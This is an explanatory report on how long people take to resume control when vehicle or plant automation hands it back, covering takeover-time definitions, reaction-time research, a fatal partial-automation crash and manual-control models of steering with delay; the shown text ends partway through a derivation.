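# Human reaction delays and takeover time when automation hands back control

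## What a handoff asks of a person, and how the time is measured

A handoff here is the period when an automated system gives control back to a person. Handoffs occur in aircraft, industrial plants and cars. For example, a car may be driving itself at 120 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway when a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane ahead. The automation cannot deal with the lorry, so it sounds a takeover request, an alert for the driver to resume control. The driver must then do whatever is needed before the car reaches the lorry. The car covers 33.3 metres every second, so it travels 67 metres in 2 seconds, 233 metres in 7 seconds and 333 metres in 10 seconds.

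When the automation hands back control, the driver, who may have been reading, must first notice the alert, look up, and move their hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals. *Road vehicles* (2020), Part 2 of a pair of technical reports from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), lists small tasks that take time at this stage, such as finding a safe place for the laptop, taking off reading glasses, and getting upright from a reclined seat. Next the driver has to work out what is going on. In one of the report's examples, there is an obstacle in the lane and another car alongside. Whether to pull out ahead of that car or behind it depends on the gap and the relative speed, and a driver who has taken in neither may decide late or steer into the other car. Only after assessing the situation can the driver sensibly choose what to do, brake or steer, and bring the car back to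 a steady line.

These steps overlap. A driver can reach for the wheel while still checking the mirrors, which is one reason researchers have trouble agreeing on when a takeover has happened.

### One timeline

Papers sometimes use different names for the same interval. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint, found one interval called "takeover time" in one paper and "takeover reaction time" in another. This report therefore uses five terms with fixed meanings. The last column of the table applies them to the lorry example, in which the alert comes 7 seconds before the car would reach the lorry. The takeover time of 2.89 seconds is the mean that Gold and colleagues measured in 2013 at the same speed and with the same amount of warning, according to Liang and colleagues. It is close to the 2.72-second average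 from a large 2019 pooling of takeover studies. The reaction time is made up for illustration.

| Term | Starts when | Ends when | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | a signal appears, here the alert | the person's response begins, say with a first movement of the eyes | 0.5 s, 17 m |
| Takeover time | the takeover request sounds (or the critical event occurs, if there is no request) | manual control begins | 2.9 s, 96 m |
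| Time budget | the takeover request sounds | the car needs a driver in control | 7 s, 233 m |
| Takeover buffer | manual control begins | the car needs a driver in control | 4.1 s, 137 m |
| Stabilisation time | manual control begins | steering and speed control return to normal | varies, and may outlast the buffer |

Researchers usually measure the time budget up to the point the automation cannot handle, assuming that the car keeps its present speed and lane. In the example, that point is the back of the lorry. A driver who takes over after 6.9 seconds still has a buffer of a tenth of a second, but will crash because the buffer has to be long enough for the whole manoeuvre.

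*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) traces the idea of a buffer to Marberger and colleagues, who in 2017 took the difference between the time available and the time needed for a safe takeover as a measure of how available a driver is. Liang and colleagues turn this round. They treat the buffer as something a designer sets in advance and adds to a predicted takeover time:

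time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

It is arithmetically the same quantity, but a harder engineering problem, because nobody knows a given driver's takeover time before the alert goes off. The review also subtracts takeover times from the time budgets recommended by a set of earlier studies. The average buffer is 6.00 seconds and the average takeover time is 2.65 seconds, so roughly 70% of a recommended budget covers the time after the driver starts to steer or brake. The 6-second figure is imprecise because some studies chose their budget for safety and others partly for comfort or efficiency, and each could only recommend a budget near the values it had tested.

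Stabilisation is the least clearly defined of the five. ISO (2018), an earlier edition of Part 1, describes it as a phase after the first intervention in which drivers may control the car worse than usual. It also states that the end of the intervention can be hard to identify because the intervention gradually becomes stabilisation.

### Where the clock stops

ISO 21959, the standard work on these transitions, defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. The definition leaves open how to identify that start in recorded data, and Liang and colleagues find two interpretations in use.

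Under the first interpretation, manual driving starts with the first physical sign that the driver is re-engaging, such as putting hands on the wheel or pressing the button that switches the automation off. Under the second, it starts with the first deliberate control input, which studies usually detect by a threshold, such as more than 2 degrees of steering or more than 10% of brake pedal travel. If a driver grabs the wheel 1.2 seconds after the alert, looks around, and turns it at 2.9 seconds, one laboratory could correctly report a takeover time of 1.2 seconds and another 2.9 seconds.

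The gap between grasping the wheel and settling back into driving matters because a distraction can affect the second without delaying the first. According to ISO, Zeeb and colleagues found in 2016 that reading a news text or watching a video made no difference to how long people took to grasp the wheel after an alert, which they did almost by reflex. But those drivers steered significantly worse while they were settling back into driving. A study that measured only the time to grasp the wheel would have missed this effect.

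Liang and colleagues choose the second endpoint for this reason and call it the driver's first conscious input. The name is slightly too strong, because a steering sensor cannot detect whether an input is conscious, and a startled jerk of three degrees passes the threshold just as a deliberate lane change does. The second endpoint is still better for most purposes, since it at least marks a moment when the driver is doing something to the car. Neither endpoint shows that the driver has understood the scene, and a takeover time is hard to use if its endpoint is not reported.

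### Level 2, Level 3 and the request that never comes

Many drivers of automated cars cannot count on an alert before they have to take over, because of how the car and driver divide the work. The usual scale for this division, from the engineering standards body SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself wherever a person could). In SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a Level 2 system supports the driver with both steering and speed, while the driver supervises continually and steps in when necessary. At Level 3, the automation does the driving under defined conditions, so the driver may look away from the road but must take over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction.

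SAE explicitly defines these roles by what the design expects of a person, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road in a car that requires it still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

The levels also determine who has to notice a problem. At Level 3 the system must recognise its own limits and alert the driver. A Level 2 system can reach a limit without detecting it, and so give no warning. Part 1 of the technical reports, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), calls this a silent failure or silent limit. The report gives the example of roadworks, where a Level 2 car follows invalid lane markings until the driver notices and steers against it. A louder alarm would not help, because nothing triggers it. A car that could detect all its limits early enough to warn the driver would meet much of what Level 3 requires.

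ISO sorts system limits by how much warning they allow. A system can announce a planned motorway exit well ahead. A construction site that the system cannot handle, the typical Level 3 case, leaves the driver a definite but limited time to take over. A limit set by sensor range, the typical Level 2 case, requires the driver to take over immediately. Even if a Level 2 system issues a request, it may switch off at the same instant, whereas a Level 3 system keeps driving for a while. If nobody responds, the Level 3 system may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as bringing the car to a stop.

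The 7-second budget in the lorry example therefore applies to Level 3. A Level 2 driver has only the time that remains once the lorry is in view. Because that driver gets no alert, researchers must measure takeover time from a critical event they choose.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Level 2 gives a person the job of watching for rare failures in a machine that nearly always works. The classic account of what is wrong with that job is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that a designer who automates whatever can be automated leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hard ones, and the automation has taken away the routine work that would have kept the operator good at them.

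Her argument has three strands, and they do not carry over to cars equally well.

One concern is the loss of manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching the automation may have become a novice again. Manual takeover also tends to come when something is already wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual. This concern is probably the weakest for today's motorists, because most of them learned to drive by hand and still do it on part of every trip. It should matter more for people who grow up with automation. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators.

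Attention is another. She cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. That finding is not specific to factories. ISO notes a related effect in drivers, who can become over-trusting and complacent after long use of a system that rarely disengages.

The third strand is the time an operator needs to understand what a process is doing. An operator in charge keeps a mental picture of the process's state, including predictions and half-made decisions, and this picture takes a while to build. Operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build it. Someone who must act quickly after a failure has to rely on minimal information. A road is easier to read than a chemical plant, but the Level 3 driver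 in the example gets only 7 seconds. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost, rather than a human takeover. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

She also concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest spending on training that person. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited her list nearly three decades later in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persist.

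### Options on paper and options in time

The driver in the middle lane can brake, move left or move right. The pedal and the wheel work until the moment of impact, so in one sense all three options stay open until then. A nominal option is any action that the controls allow, whether or not the person could perform it in time. A usable option is an action that the person could notice, choose and complete in the time left.

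Suppose hard braking on a dry road slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. Stopping from 120 km/h then takes 4.2 seconds and 69 metres, so the driver must be braking hard by 4.9 seconds after the alert. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.9 seconds has 2 seconds to spare. A driver who needs 5.5 seconds has only 50 metres left and hits the lorry at a little over 60 km/h. Stopping was possible in principle, but this driver could only brake to reduce the impact. A 2-second budget would leave 67 metres, which is too short for anyone to stop in, however fast they react.

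Changing lanes takes more preparation than braking, because the driver has to know what is in the next lane and how fast any car there is going. A driver who has just looked up from a book may be ready to brake but not yet ready to change lanes in either direction. Counting options from the controls alone always gives three (braking and a lane change to either side), which overstates what this driver can do at first. A measure in bits of how much the driver's actions could change the outcome makes the same error if it leaves out the delay before each option becomes usable.

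A real crash closely resembled this case. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, covers a collision in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024. A Ford with a Level 2 system engaged was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in the centre lane of a motorway when it hit a stationary Honda, whose driver died. The road was straight, and the Honda was in clear view for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or some 12 seconds. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it might brake for signs and bridges by mistake. The car's separate emergency braking did not activate either, and the car issued no takeover request.

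The driver got two alerts for looking away from the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, but neither warned him about the Honda. He got no alert in the last 5 seconds. He was glancing back and forth between the navigation screen and the windscreen, and his final look at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. He neither braked nor steered. A driver further ahead had met the same Honda moments earlier and swerved into the right-hand lane.

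NTSB concluded that the Ford driver had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and begin an evasive manoeuvre, which is fair if it describes an attentive driver in his place. At the second alert the car was still about 267 metres from the Honda, farther than the 7-second budget in the lorry example would have given. Braking was a usable option for this driver at that point only if we assume he could have looked up and kept looking. His attention was actually on the screen, with brief glances at the road, and in that state he could not respond to a stopped car he had not properly seen. By his final glance the Honda was less than 7 metres away, and no driver could have done anything useful.

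## Laboratory measurements of how fast people react

A person who is watching a lamp with a finger already on a key needs about 0.2 seconds to press the key when the lamp lights up, which is as long as the Ford driver's last look at the road. Deliberate responses do not get much faster than this, and anything else a driver has to do adds time. Psychologists have been measuring these added delays for more than 150 years.

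### Simple reactions and Donders's subtraction

The lamp-and-key task measures simple reaction time, which is how long people take to respond when there is one possible signal and one possible response. Young adults average around 0.2 seconds for a light and a few hundredths of a second less for a sound. Experimenters vary the wait before the signal because people who can predict when it will come press too early.

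Franciscus Donders, a Dutch physiologist, wanted to know how much of a person's reaction time is spent thinking. In an experiment he published in 1868, one person called out a syllable and another repeated it as fast as possible. In the simple version the syllable was always "ki", and the average reaction time was 201 milliseconds. In the choice version the caller could use any of several syllables and the listener repeated whichever came, which took 284 milliseconds. In a third version the caller again used several syllables but the listener responded only to "ki", which took 237 milliseconds.

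The third version requires the listener to tell the syllables apart but not to choose between answers. Donders therefore calculated by subtraction that telling the syllables apart took 36 milliseconds (237 − 201) and choosing an answer took 47 milliseconds (284 − 237).

The method assumes that adding a mental step leaves the other steps unchanged, but critics soon objected that it may not. Someone who knows the answer will be "ki" can have their mouth ready, so the simple task may shorten the movement as well as remove the thinking. That makes the estimates for individual steps doubtful, though choosing reliably takes longer than simply reacting. Researchers can now also look for the steps in brain recordings. Rosenberg, McGlashan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ad hoc categorization of hazards is no slower than basic level categorization* that such recordings show people categorising objects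 and scenes within 150 to 250 milliseconds, whereas a reaction time also includes the decision and the movement.

### More choices take longer

Reaction time grows with the number of possible signals, but each added signal costs less than the one before. William Hick in 1952 and Ray Hyman in 1953 described the pattern with what is now the Hick-Hyman law. For n equally likely choices,

RT = a + b log₂(n)

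The term log₂(n) is the uncertainty in bits, or the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of n possibilities. The constant a is the part of the reaction time that does not depend on the number of choices, and b is the time added per bit, so each doubling of the choices adds b.

Hick drew on measurements that Julius Merkel had published in 1885. Merkel showed people one of up to ten numerals, and they pressed the key under the matching finger. A straight line fitted to his ten averages gives a = 173 milliseconds and b = 138 milliseconds. The law then predicts:

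- for two choices, 173 + 138 × 1 = 311 milliseconds (Merkel measured 316)
- for eight choices, 173 + 138 × 3 = 587 milliseconds (Merkel measured 603)

With the same constants, a driver choosing between braking, moving left and moving right would need 392 milliseconds, about 0.2 seconds more than with one option. A car at 120 km/h travels about 7 metres in that extra time. The real delay may be smaller, because the constant b depends on how naturally the response matches the signal. In 1959 J. A. Leonard had people press with whichever finger he vibrated, and going from two fingers to eight barely slowed them. Braking for an obstacle is also very well practised. The number of manoeuvres is therefore a small part of a driver's problem. Finding out whether the next lane is free is a much larger part, and the law does not cover it.

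Hyman also varied how often each signal appeared. A signal with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so people should take longer to respond to a rare signal than to a common one, and Hyman found that they did.

### A second response waits for the first

A driver who gets a takeover request may have to respond twice in quick succession, first to the alert and then to a hazard such as a lorry. In the laboratory version, a person hears a tone and presses one of two keys to show whether it is high or low. Shortly afterwards a letter appears, and the person presses another key to identify it. The experimenter varies the gap between the tone and the letter. When the gap is long, each response takes its normal time. As the gap shrinks below a few hundred milliseconds, the response to the letter gets slower, often by 0.2 or 0.3 seconds at the shortest gaps. Psychologists call this the psychological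 refractory period.

The usual explanation is a bottleneck in choosing responses. People can perceive two signals at once and can move while thinking, but they can select only one response at a time. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 200 to select a response and 100 to move, and the letter follows the tone by 50 milliseconds. The person has perceived the letter 150 milliseconds after the tone starts, but is still selecting a response to the tone until 300 milliseconds. This delays the response to the letter by 150 milliseconds, raising its reaction time from 400 to 550. With a gap of 200 milliseconds or more, there would be no delay. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the data fairly well.

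Even though drivers are well practised at braking, they brake more slowly when they have to respond to another signal at nearly the same time. Levy, Pashler and Boer had people in a driving simulator brake for the car ahead while doing a small counting task, and reported in 2006 that braking got slower as the two signals moved closer together in time. The delay is short compared with a 7-second time budget for taking over, but it matters more in a Level 2 car if an alert and a hazard arrive together with a second or two left.

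### Calling off an action

Drivers sometimes need to hold back an action, such as when they are about to swerve left and see a car in that lane. Whether they can still cancel the swerve depends on how far it has progressed.

The stop-signal task measures how quickly a person can cancel a response. The person presses a left or right key to match an arrow on a screen. On about a quarter of the trials, a tone follows the arrow, telling them not to press. If they stop in time, the computer plays the tone 50 milliseconds later next time, and if they fail, it plays the tone 50 milliseconds earlier. The delay settles at a length where they succeed half the time.

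Researchers can't directly observe when a person finishes cancelling a movement, because a successful stop leaves no response to record. In 1984, Gordon Logan and William Cowan estimated the stopping time by treating each trial as a race between a process that starts the action and another that stops it. When people manage to stop on half the trials, the stopping process must on average finish when the typical press would have begun. If the median press comes 450 milliseconds after the arrow that prompts it, and the tone that signals a stop comes at 230 milliseconds, stopping took 220 milliseconds. Healthy young adults usually take between 200 and 250 milliseconds to stop.

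People can no longer stop an action during roughly the last fifth to quarter of a second before it becomes visible. At 120 km/h, a car travels 7 or 8 metres in that time. The time estimate comes from experiments in which people knew that a stop signal might come and the action was a brief key press. A driver can still correct a swerve after it has begun, but the correction is a new action with its own reaction time.

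### Braking when the hazard is a surprise

Brake reaction time usually runs from when a hazard appears to when the foot reaches the brake pedal, so it includes moving the foot from the accelerator. It excludes the time the brakes take to engage, which Visual Expert, the website of human-factors researcher Marc Green, counts separately as device response time.

Green reviewed the published measurements in 2000 and identified expectation as the biggest influence on reaction time. The table shows Green's estimates, as given in *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, 2016), and the distance a car covers in each time at 120 km/h.

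| What the driver expects | Example | Brake reaction time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully expects the event | a signal whose time and place the driver knows | 0.70–0.75 s | 23–25 m |
| Does not expect it, but it is common | brake lights on the car ahead | 1.25 s | 42 m |
| Is surprised | something suddenly moves into the car's path | 1.5 s | 50 m |

The same foot makes the same movement in all three cases, so most of the difference must come from perceiving and deciding. Ruscio, Ciceri and Biassoni (2015) found support for this in an experiment on real roads, where they used a driver-assistance device to shape what drivers expected before they had to brake. Misleading warnings slowed the visual search for the hazard, while accurate ones sped up the decision. Surprising events slowed the decision steps before the driver pressed the brake.

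The exact figures are in dispute. One critic, replying to Green in the same journal, agreed that no single brake reaction time fits every situation but thought that Green's three values still grouped many different tasks together without enough regard for how urgent each one was. For example, when a traffic light turns yellow and the driver is close to the stop line, the median response is under 1 second, well below the 1.25 seconds Green gives for events of that kind. Measurements also vary between studies. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports a mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object across four coordinated braking studies. *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers* reports a mean of 1.5 seconds for drivers in their own cars on real roads, who had already driven for some time without suspecting anything. The 70-year-olds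 in that study were no slower on average than the people in their twenties and thirties.

Markkula questioned the measurement itself, using recordings of real rear-end crashes and near-crashes. Drivers typically began braking less than a second after the image of the car ahead was visibly growing at some threshold rate, and sooner in more urgent cases. This is a problem for any fixed reaction time because it is unclear when the signal starts. Unlike a lamp that comes on at a definite moment, a stationary lorry is in view long before it looks like a threat. The rate at which its image expands is approximately its width times the closing speed, divided by the square of the distance. For a lorry 2.5 metres wide and a car approaching at 120 km/h, that is about 0.1 degrees per second at 200 metres, 0.5 at 100 metres and 1.9 at 50 metres. A researcher who starts the clock when the lorry comes into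 view will report a much longer reaction time for the same driver than one who starts it when the expansion becomes noticeable.

The criticism seems right for hazards that build up gradually. Green's ordering still holds, and half a second to a second is a reasonable rough estimate of how much surprise adds to an attentive driver's reaction time.

### What a glimpse is enough for

Brake studies mostly test people who are already looking at the road. To explain why the San Antonio driver's brief glances helped him so little, NTSB cites three experiments on people who have just looked up.

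*Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards* (Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues, 2020; dated 2019 by the NTSB) measured how long people need to see a road scene to spot a hazard in it. According to the MIT News article *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, 49 people sat in front of a large screen with a toy steering wheel and pedals and watched snippets of dashcam video, about half of which showed a hazard. A burst of visual noise came before and after each snippet. People pressed the brake if they had seen a hazard and the accelerator if they had not. The next snippet was longer after a wrong answer and shorter after a right one, so the length gradually approached what each person needed.

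Drivers aged 20 to 25 needed 220 milliseconds to detect a hazard and drivers aged 55 to 69 needed 403. In a second test, which required steering left or right to avoid the hazard, the younger group needed 388 milliseconds of viewing and the older group needed 605.

These times are how long the video was visible, so MIT News was misleading when it presented them as the time people need to "detect and react". People answered afterwards, and the experiment did not count the time it takes to look up from a phone or turn a wheel. The result is still impressive, because it means that people can take in a moving road scene at a glance without searching it piece by piece. The difference between the two tests also matters for handoffs. Younger drivers needed about 170 milliseconds more viewing to know which way to go than to know that something was wrong, and older drivers needed about 200 milliseconds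 more.

### Rare hazards

Half of Wolfe's clips contained a hazard, a far higher proportion than on any real road. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested what happens when hazards are rarer. They showed people 333-millisecond clips, about one and a half times as long as the average young adult needs to detect a hazard, and told them after each answer whether it was correct.

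The same 16 participants missed 18% of hazards when half the clips contained one and 40% when 4% did. In a further experiment with 32 people, the miss rate was 37% when one clip in ten contained a hazard and 57% when one in a hundred did. Warning half of these people about the effect and asking them to watch out for it made no significant difference.

The standard analysis showed that people could still tell hazards from normal scenes about as well as before (their sensitivity), but they wanted much more evidence before they said "hazard" (a stricter criterion). False alarms therefore fell from 8.6% of harmless clips to 1.4%.

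The strict criterion was sensible in the experiment, which treated misses and false alarms as equally bad. Of the 500 clips in the 4% condition, 20 showed a hazard and 480 did not, and people made about 8 misses and 7 false alarms, or 15 errors. With the looser criterion from the other condition, they would have made about 4 misses and 41 false alarms, or 45 errors. On a motorway, however, a needless tap on the brake usually does much less harm than hitting a lorry.

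The 57% miss rate that NTSB quotes needs some care because each person saw only five hazards in that condition, and the figure represents 91 misses out of 160. It also depends on feedback. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling people after each clip whether they were right, they missed 27% of hazards when hazards were rare and 24% when they were common, and the difference was not significant. Drivers don't have anyone telling them whether they were right, though the paper suggests that they may supply their own feedback each time they notice that they braked unnecessarily. Drivers also normally get more than one glimpse of a hazard.

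On the other hand, one hazard in every hundred clips is still one for every 33 seconds of video, far more than a driver meets on the road. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) combined these data with danger ratings from 48 other drivers and found that people missed even the most dangerous hazards more often when hazards were rare. Drivers supervising automation that nearly always works would therefore probably also miss more hazards, but 57% is not an estimate of the share they would miss.

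Expectation also changes how people use a warning. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, a sound accompanied the start of the hazard in two experiments. People took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond in the experiment where every clip contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds in the one where half did. The experiments differed in other ways, so how often hazards appeared may not explain the whole gap. But 0.28 seconds is close to a simple reaction time, so people who knew a hazard was certain may have responded as soon as they heard the sound, while the others had to check the road first.

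### Looking away for longer

In the third experiment, by Horrey and Wickens, people drove a simulator by hand. Occasionally, after they looked down at something inside the car and back up, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds before they would hit it. The NTSB reports that after glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and never crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and sometimes crashed.

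The hazard appeared only after the driver's eyes were back on the road, so the extra half-second can't be explained by the driver looking away when it appeared. A plausible cause is that the longer glance left the driver with an out-of-date picture of the traffic, which they had to correct before they could act. The half-second cut the time left for the manoeuvre from 1 second to 0.5.

These are averages, and the main point of Horrey and Wickens's 2007 paper was that averages can mislead. Crashes come from unusually long glances and unusually slow responses, so one display can be more dangerous than another with the same average glance time. Someone designing a handoff likewise needs to know how long the slowest drivers take.

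### Why these times are a lower bound

Nearly everyone in these experiments was waiting for a familiar kind of signal, knew how to respond, and had their eyes and fingers in position. Even the unsuspecting drivers in the road studies were already driving, with a foot on or near the pedals and a fresh memory of the traffic. A Level 3 driver who has been reading has none of these advantages. Benjamin Wolfe gave MIT News a rough estimate of about 1.5 seconds for a driver with eyes on the road to avoid a hazard. For a driver looking away, he added perhaps 0.2 seconds for the car to raise the alarm and a few tenths more for the driver to move their head and eyes, not counting the time needed to get back on the controls.

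Laboratory times therefore set a lower bound on the times to expect in a handoff, provided both measure the same response. Grabbing the wheel when an alarm sounds is close to a simple reaction, and a takeover time measured to that point could well be shorter than Green's 1.5 seconds for a surprised driver to brake. Measuring to the first deliberate steering or braking gives a fairer comparison. The average driver in the lorry example took 2.9 seconds, and the Hick-Hyman law with Merkel's constants accounts for only 0.4 seconds of that.

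## Control models of a person steering with a delay

Keeping a car in its lane takes a stream of small corrections, each based on what the driver saw a moment earlier, whereas a reaction time measures a single response to a signal. Engineers began modelling this kind of continuous control during the Second World War, when they needed to know how well gunners could follow moving targets, and later applied the models to pilots. The models explain why a delay of a few tenths of a second limits what even an attentive person can control.

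### Correcting an error with old information

Feedback control means comparing where something is with where it should be and acting to reduce the difference, called the error. The gain is the strength of the correction for a given error. A driver who sees the car drifting left steers right, looks again and adjusts.

The driver always acts on the error as it was a short time ago. This does little harm if the error changes slowly, but if it changes quickly, the car may already be back in the middle of the lane, or past it, when the correction takes effect. The correction then steers the car away from the middle.

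Suppose a pointer on a screen is 10 mm to the right of centre, and a joystick sets the pointer's speed. The person moves the pointer back at 3 mm per second for every millimetre of error they saw 0.3 seconds earlier. For the first 0.3 seconds, the pointer stays still. For the next 0.3 seconds, the person responds to the original 10 mm error, so the pointer moves at 30 mm per second and reaches 1 mm from the centre. The person is still responding to earlier, larger errors, so the pointer overshoots the centre by about 4 mm. It then swings back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts.

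If the person corrects twice as hard, the pointer overshoots by 13 mm, which is more than the original error. The next swing takes it 16 mm to the other side, and the swings keep growing.

### The crossover model

Before the war, two British researchers wrote that it was almost impossible to calculate how an aircraft would move under a pilot's control, because pilots change how they fly from one aircraft to another. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, bring together three decades of experiments that showed a way around this problem. People adjust their behaviour to each machine so that the person and the machine together behave in much the same way.

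In the standard experiment, a person uses a stick to keep a dot on a fixed line while a computer pushes the dot around. The disturbance looks random but is often a sum of sine waves, which lets researchers measure the response to each frequency separately. The screen shows only the current error, so the person cannot see the disturbance in advance.

One of the people tested was a professional instructor pilot. When the stick set the dot's speed, the pilot's stick movements looked like a scaled copy of the error 0.14 seconds earlier, plus some small random wiggles. We can therefore describe the pilot by a gain Kp and a delay τ. The machine has a gain Kc and adds up the stick's position over time to produce the dot's position. In control engineering, e^(−τs) stands for a delay and 1/s for adding up over time, so the person and machine in series are

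Kp e^(−τs) × Kc/s = ωc e^(−τs)/s, where ωc = Kp Kc.

In the crossover model, the effective time delay τ combines perception, decision and muscle lag into a single number. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II*, a set of lecture slides from 2011, gives 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as typical. That can be shorter than a simple reaction time, probably because the person is already moving the stick and has only one kind of response to make.

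The other number, ωc, is the crossover frequency. If the error swings back and forth at a frequency ω, the corrections are ωc/ω times as large as the error, so the person corrects slow swings more strongly than fast ones. At ωc, the correction and the error are the same size. In the pointer example, ωc was 3 radians per second, which is about one full swing (2π radians) every two seconds.

The model is accurate only for frequencies near ωc, but the behaviour near ωc largely determines whether the swings die away or grow.

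### The limit on how hard a person can correct

Consider an error that swings at the crossover frequency. The dot's position lags a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees, or π/2 radians) behind the stick because the machine adds up the stick's movements over time. The person's delay adds another ωcτ radians. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, a correction meant to oppose the error arrives when the error has changed sign, and so adds to it. To keep the swings from growing, the person needs

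π/2 + ωcτ < π, which means ωcτ < π/2.

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the crossover frequency must stay below 1.571/0.3 = 5.2 radians per second for the swings to die out. At this limit, the dot swings forever, and each full swing takes four delays, or 1.2 seconds. The swings grew in the pointer example's harder correction because its crossover frequency was 6 radians per second, which is above the limit.

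The phase margin is the extra phase lag the loop could take before becoming unstable. At ωc = 3 rad/s and τ = 0.3 s, the delay contributes 0.9 radians, or 52 degrees, which leaves a margin of 90 − 52 = 38 degrees. McRuer and Krendel show that the loop starts to oscillate well before it becomes unstable, once ωcτ exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. A person with a 0.3-second delay would have to keep ωc below about 1.2 rad/s to avoid oscillation.

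Such gentle control would follow the target badly. For a disturbance made up of frequencies up to ωi, McRuer and Krendel derive an approximate rule:

mean squared error / mean squared disturbance = (1/3)(ωi/ωc)²

If ωi is 1 and ωc is 3, the typical error is 19% of the typical disturbance. Halving ωc would double the error. This gives people a reason to correct as hard as they can without oscillating too much.

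The rule fails when the disturbance changes quickly compared with the person's delay. Correcting harder can then increase the error. People reduce their gain when ωi rises above about 80% of their usual crossover frequency, apparently to adjust for this.

### Adapting to different machines

The table shows how the instructor pilot adapted to three machines. McRuer and Krendel found these delays by sliding the recorded traces against each other until they matched. The last column gives estimates from frequency analysis of a larger set of experiments.

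| What the stick does | Similar task | What the pilot responded to | Pilot's delay | Delay in larger data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the dot's speed | Controlling a car's heading | Size of the error | 0.14 s | 0.18 s |
| Sets the dot's acceleration | Keeping a car in its lane with little view of the road ahead | How fast the error was changing | 0.43 s | 0.33 s |
| Sets the dot's speed, while the error also grows by itself | Keeping an aircraft from drifting into a spiral | Size of the error | 0.07 s | 0.13 s |

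When the stick controls the dot's acceleration, the dot keeps moving after the stick returns to the centre, so the person has to start slowing it before it reaches the line. They can do this by responding to how fast the error is changing, but that takes longer than responding to the error's size. In the larger data set, the crossover frequency was 4.75 when people controlled the dot's speed and 3.25 when they controlled its acceleration. The phase margins work out to about 41 and 29 degrees, so people had less room for mistakes in the harder acceleration task, even though they corrected less forcefully.

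The second row matters for handoffs. An attentive driver looks well ahead and can steer to keep the car pointing along the road. A driver who has just looked up and is steering by the nearest lane markings may have the harder control task, with its longer delay, until they take in the road ahead.

People also adapt within a task. If a machine becomes twice as sensitive, a practised person moves the stick half as far, so the crossover frequency stays the same. The effective delay shrinks by about 0.08 seconds for every radian per second added to the disturbance's range of frequencies. McRuer and Krendel attribute the shorter delay mainly to people tensing their muscles.

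These measurements are of people performing close to their best. The participants were motivated, well trained and fully attentive to the task, and the experimenters avoided disruptive surroundings.

### Oscillations that pilots cause

A pilot can push an aircraft past the stability limit, making it swing up and down or from side to side because the pilot's corrections arrive too late. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. Despite the name, the aircraft often contributes to the problem, and McRuer and Krendel add its delays to the pilot's. If the pilot's delay is 0.3 seconds and the flight computer adds 0.1 seconds, the highest stable crossover frequency drops from 5.2 to 3.9 radians per second, and a pilot whose corrections were safe before may now exceed the limit.

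In October 1977 the Space Shuttle *Enterprise*, a test vehicle, began to oscillate as astronaut Fred Haise tried to land it at a precise spot. Delays in its control system contributed. Precise control requires a high crossover frequency, so these oscillations are most likely when they are most dangerous. The usual remedy is to correct more gently or let go of the controls for a moment, which is hard to do close to the ground. The oscillation in *Enterprise* stopped when Haise eased off the controls.

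The same mechanism could affect a driver who takes over late. Drivers tend to steer harder when they feel rushed, and a hard correction followed by an equally hard one in the opposite direction can turn a recoverable drift into a skid.

### Systems that run away

Some systems move away from where they should be unless someone keeps correcting them. An example is a car that oversteers, meaning that its tail tends to swing out, once it goes above a certain speed. In the simplest case, the error x grows at a rate proportional to its own size, and the person opposes it in proportion to what it was τ seconds earlier:

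dx/dt = λ x(t) − k x(t − τ)

Here λ is the growth rate and k is the person's gain. Without correction, the error doubles every 0.69/λ seconds.

The gain has to be greater than λ, because otherwise the correction is too weak to stop the growth. It also has an upper limit, above which the corrections cause growing swings. At this upper limit the error swings steadily at some frequency ω. Putting a steady swing into the equation gives two conditions:

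k cos(ωτ) = λ and k sin(ωτ) = ω

Dividing the second by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/λ, which we can rewrite as

tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(λτ).

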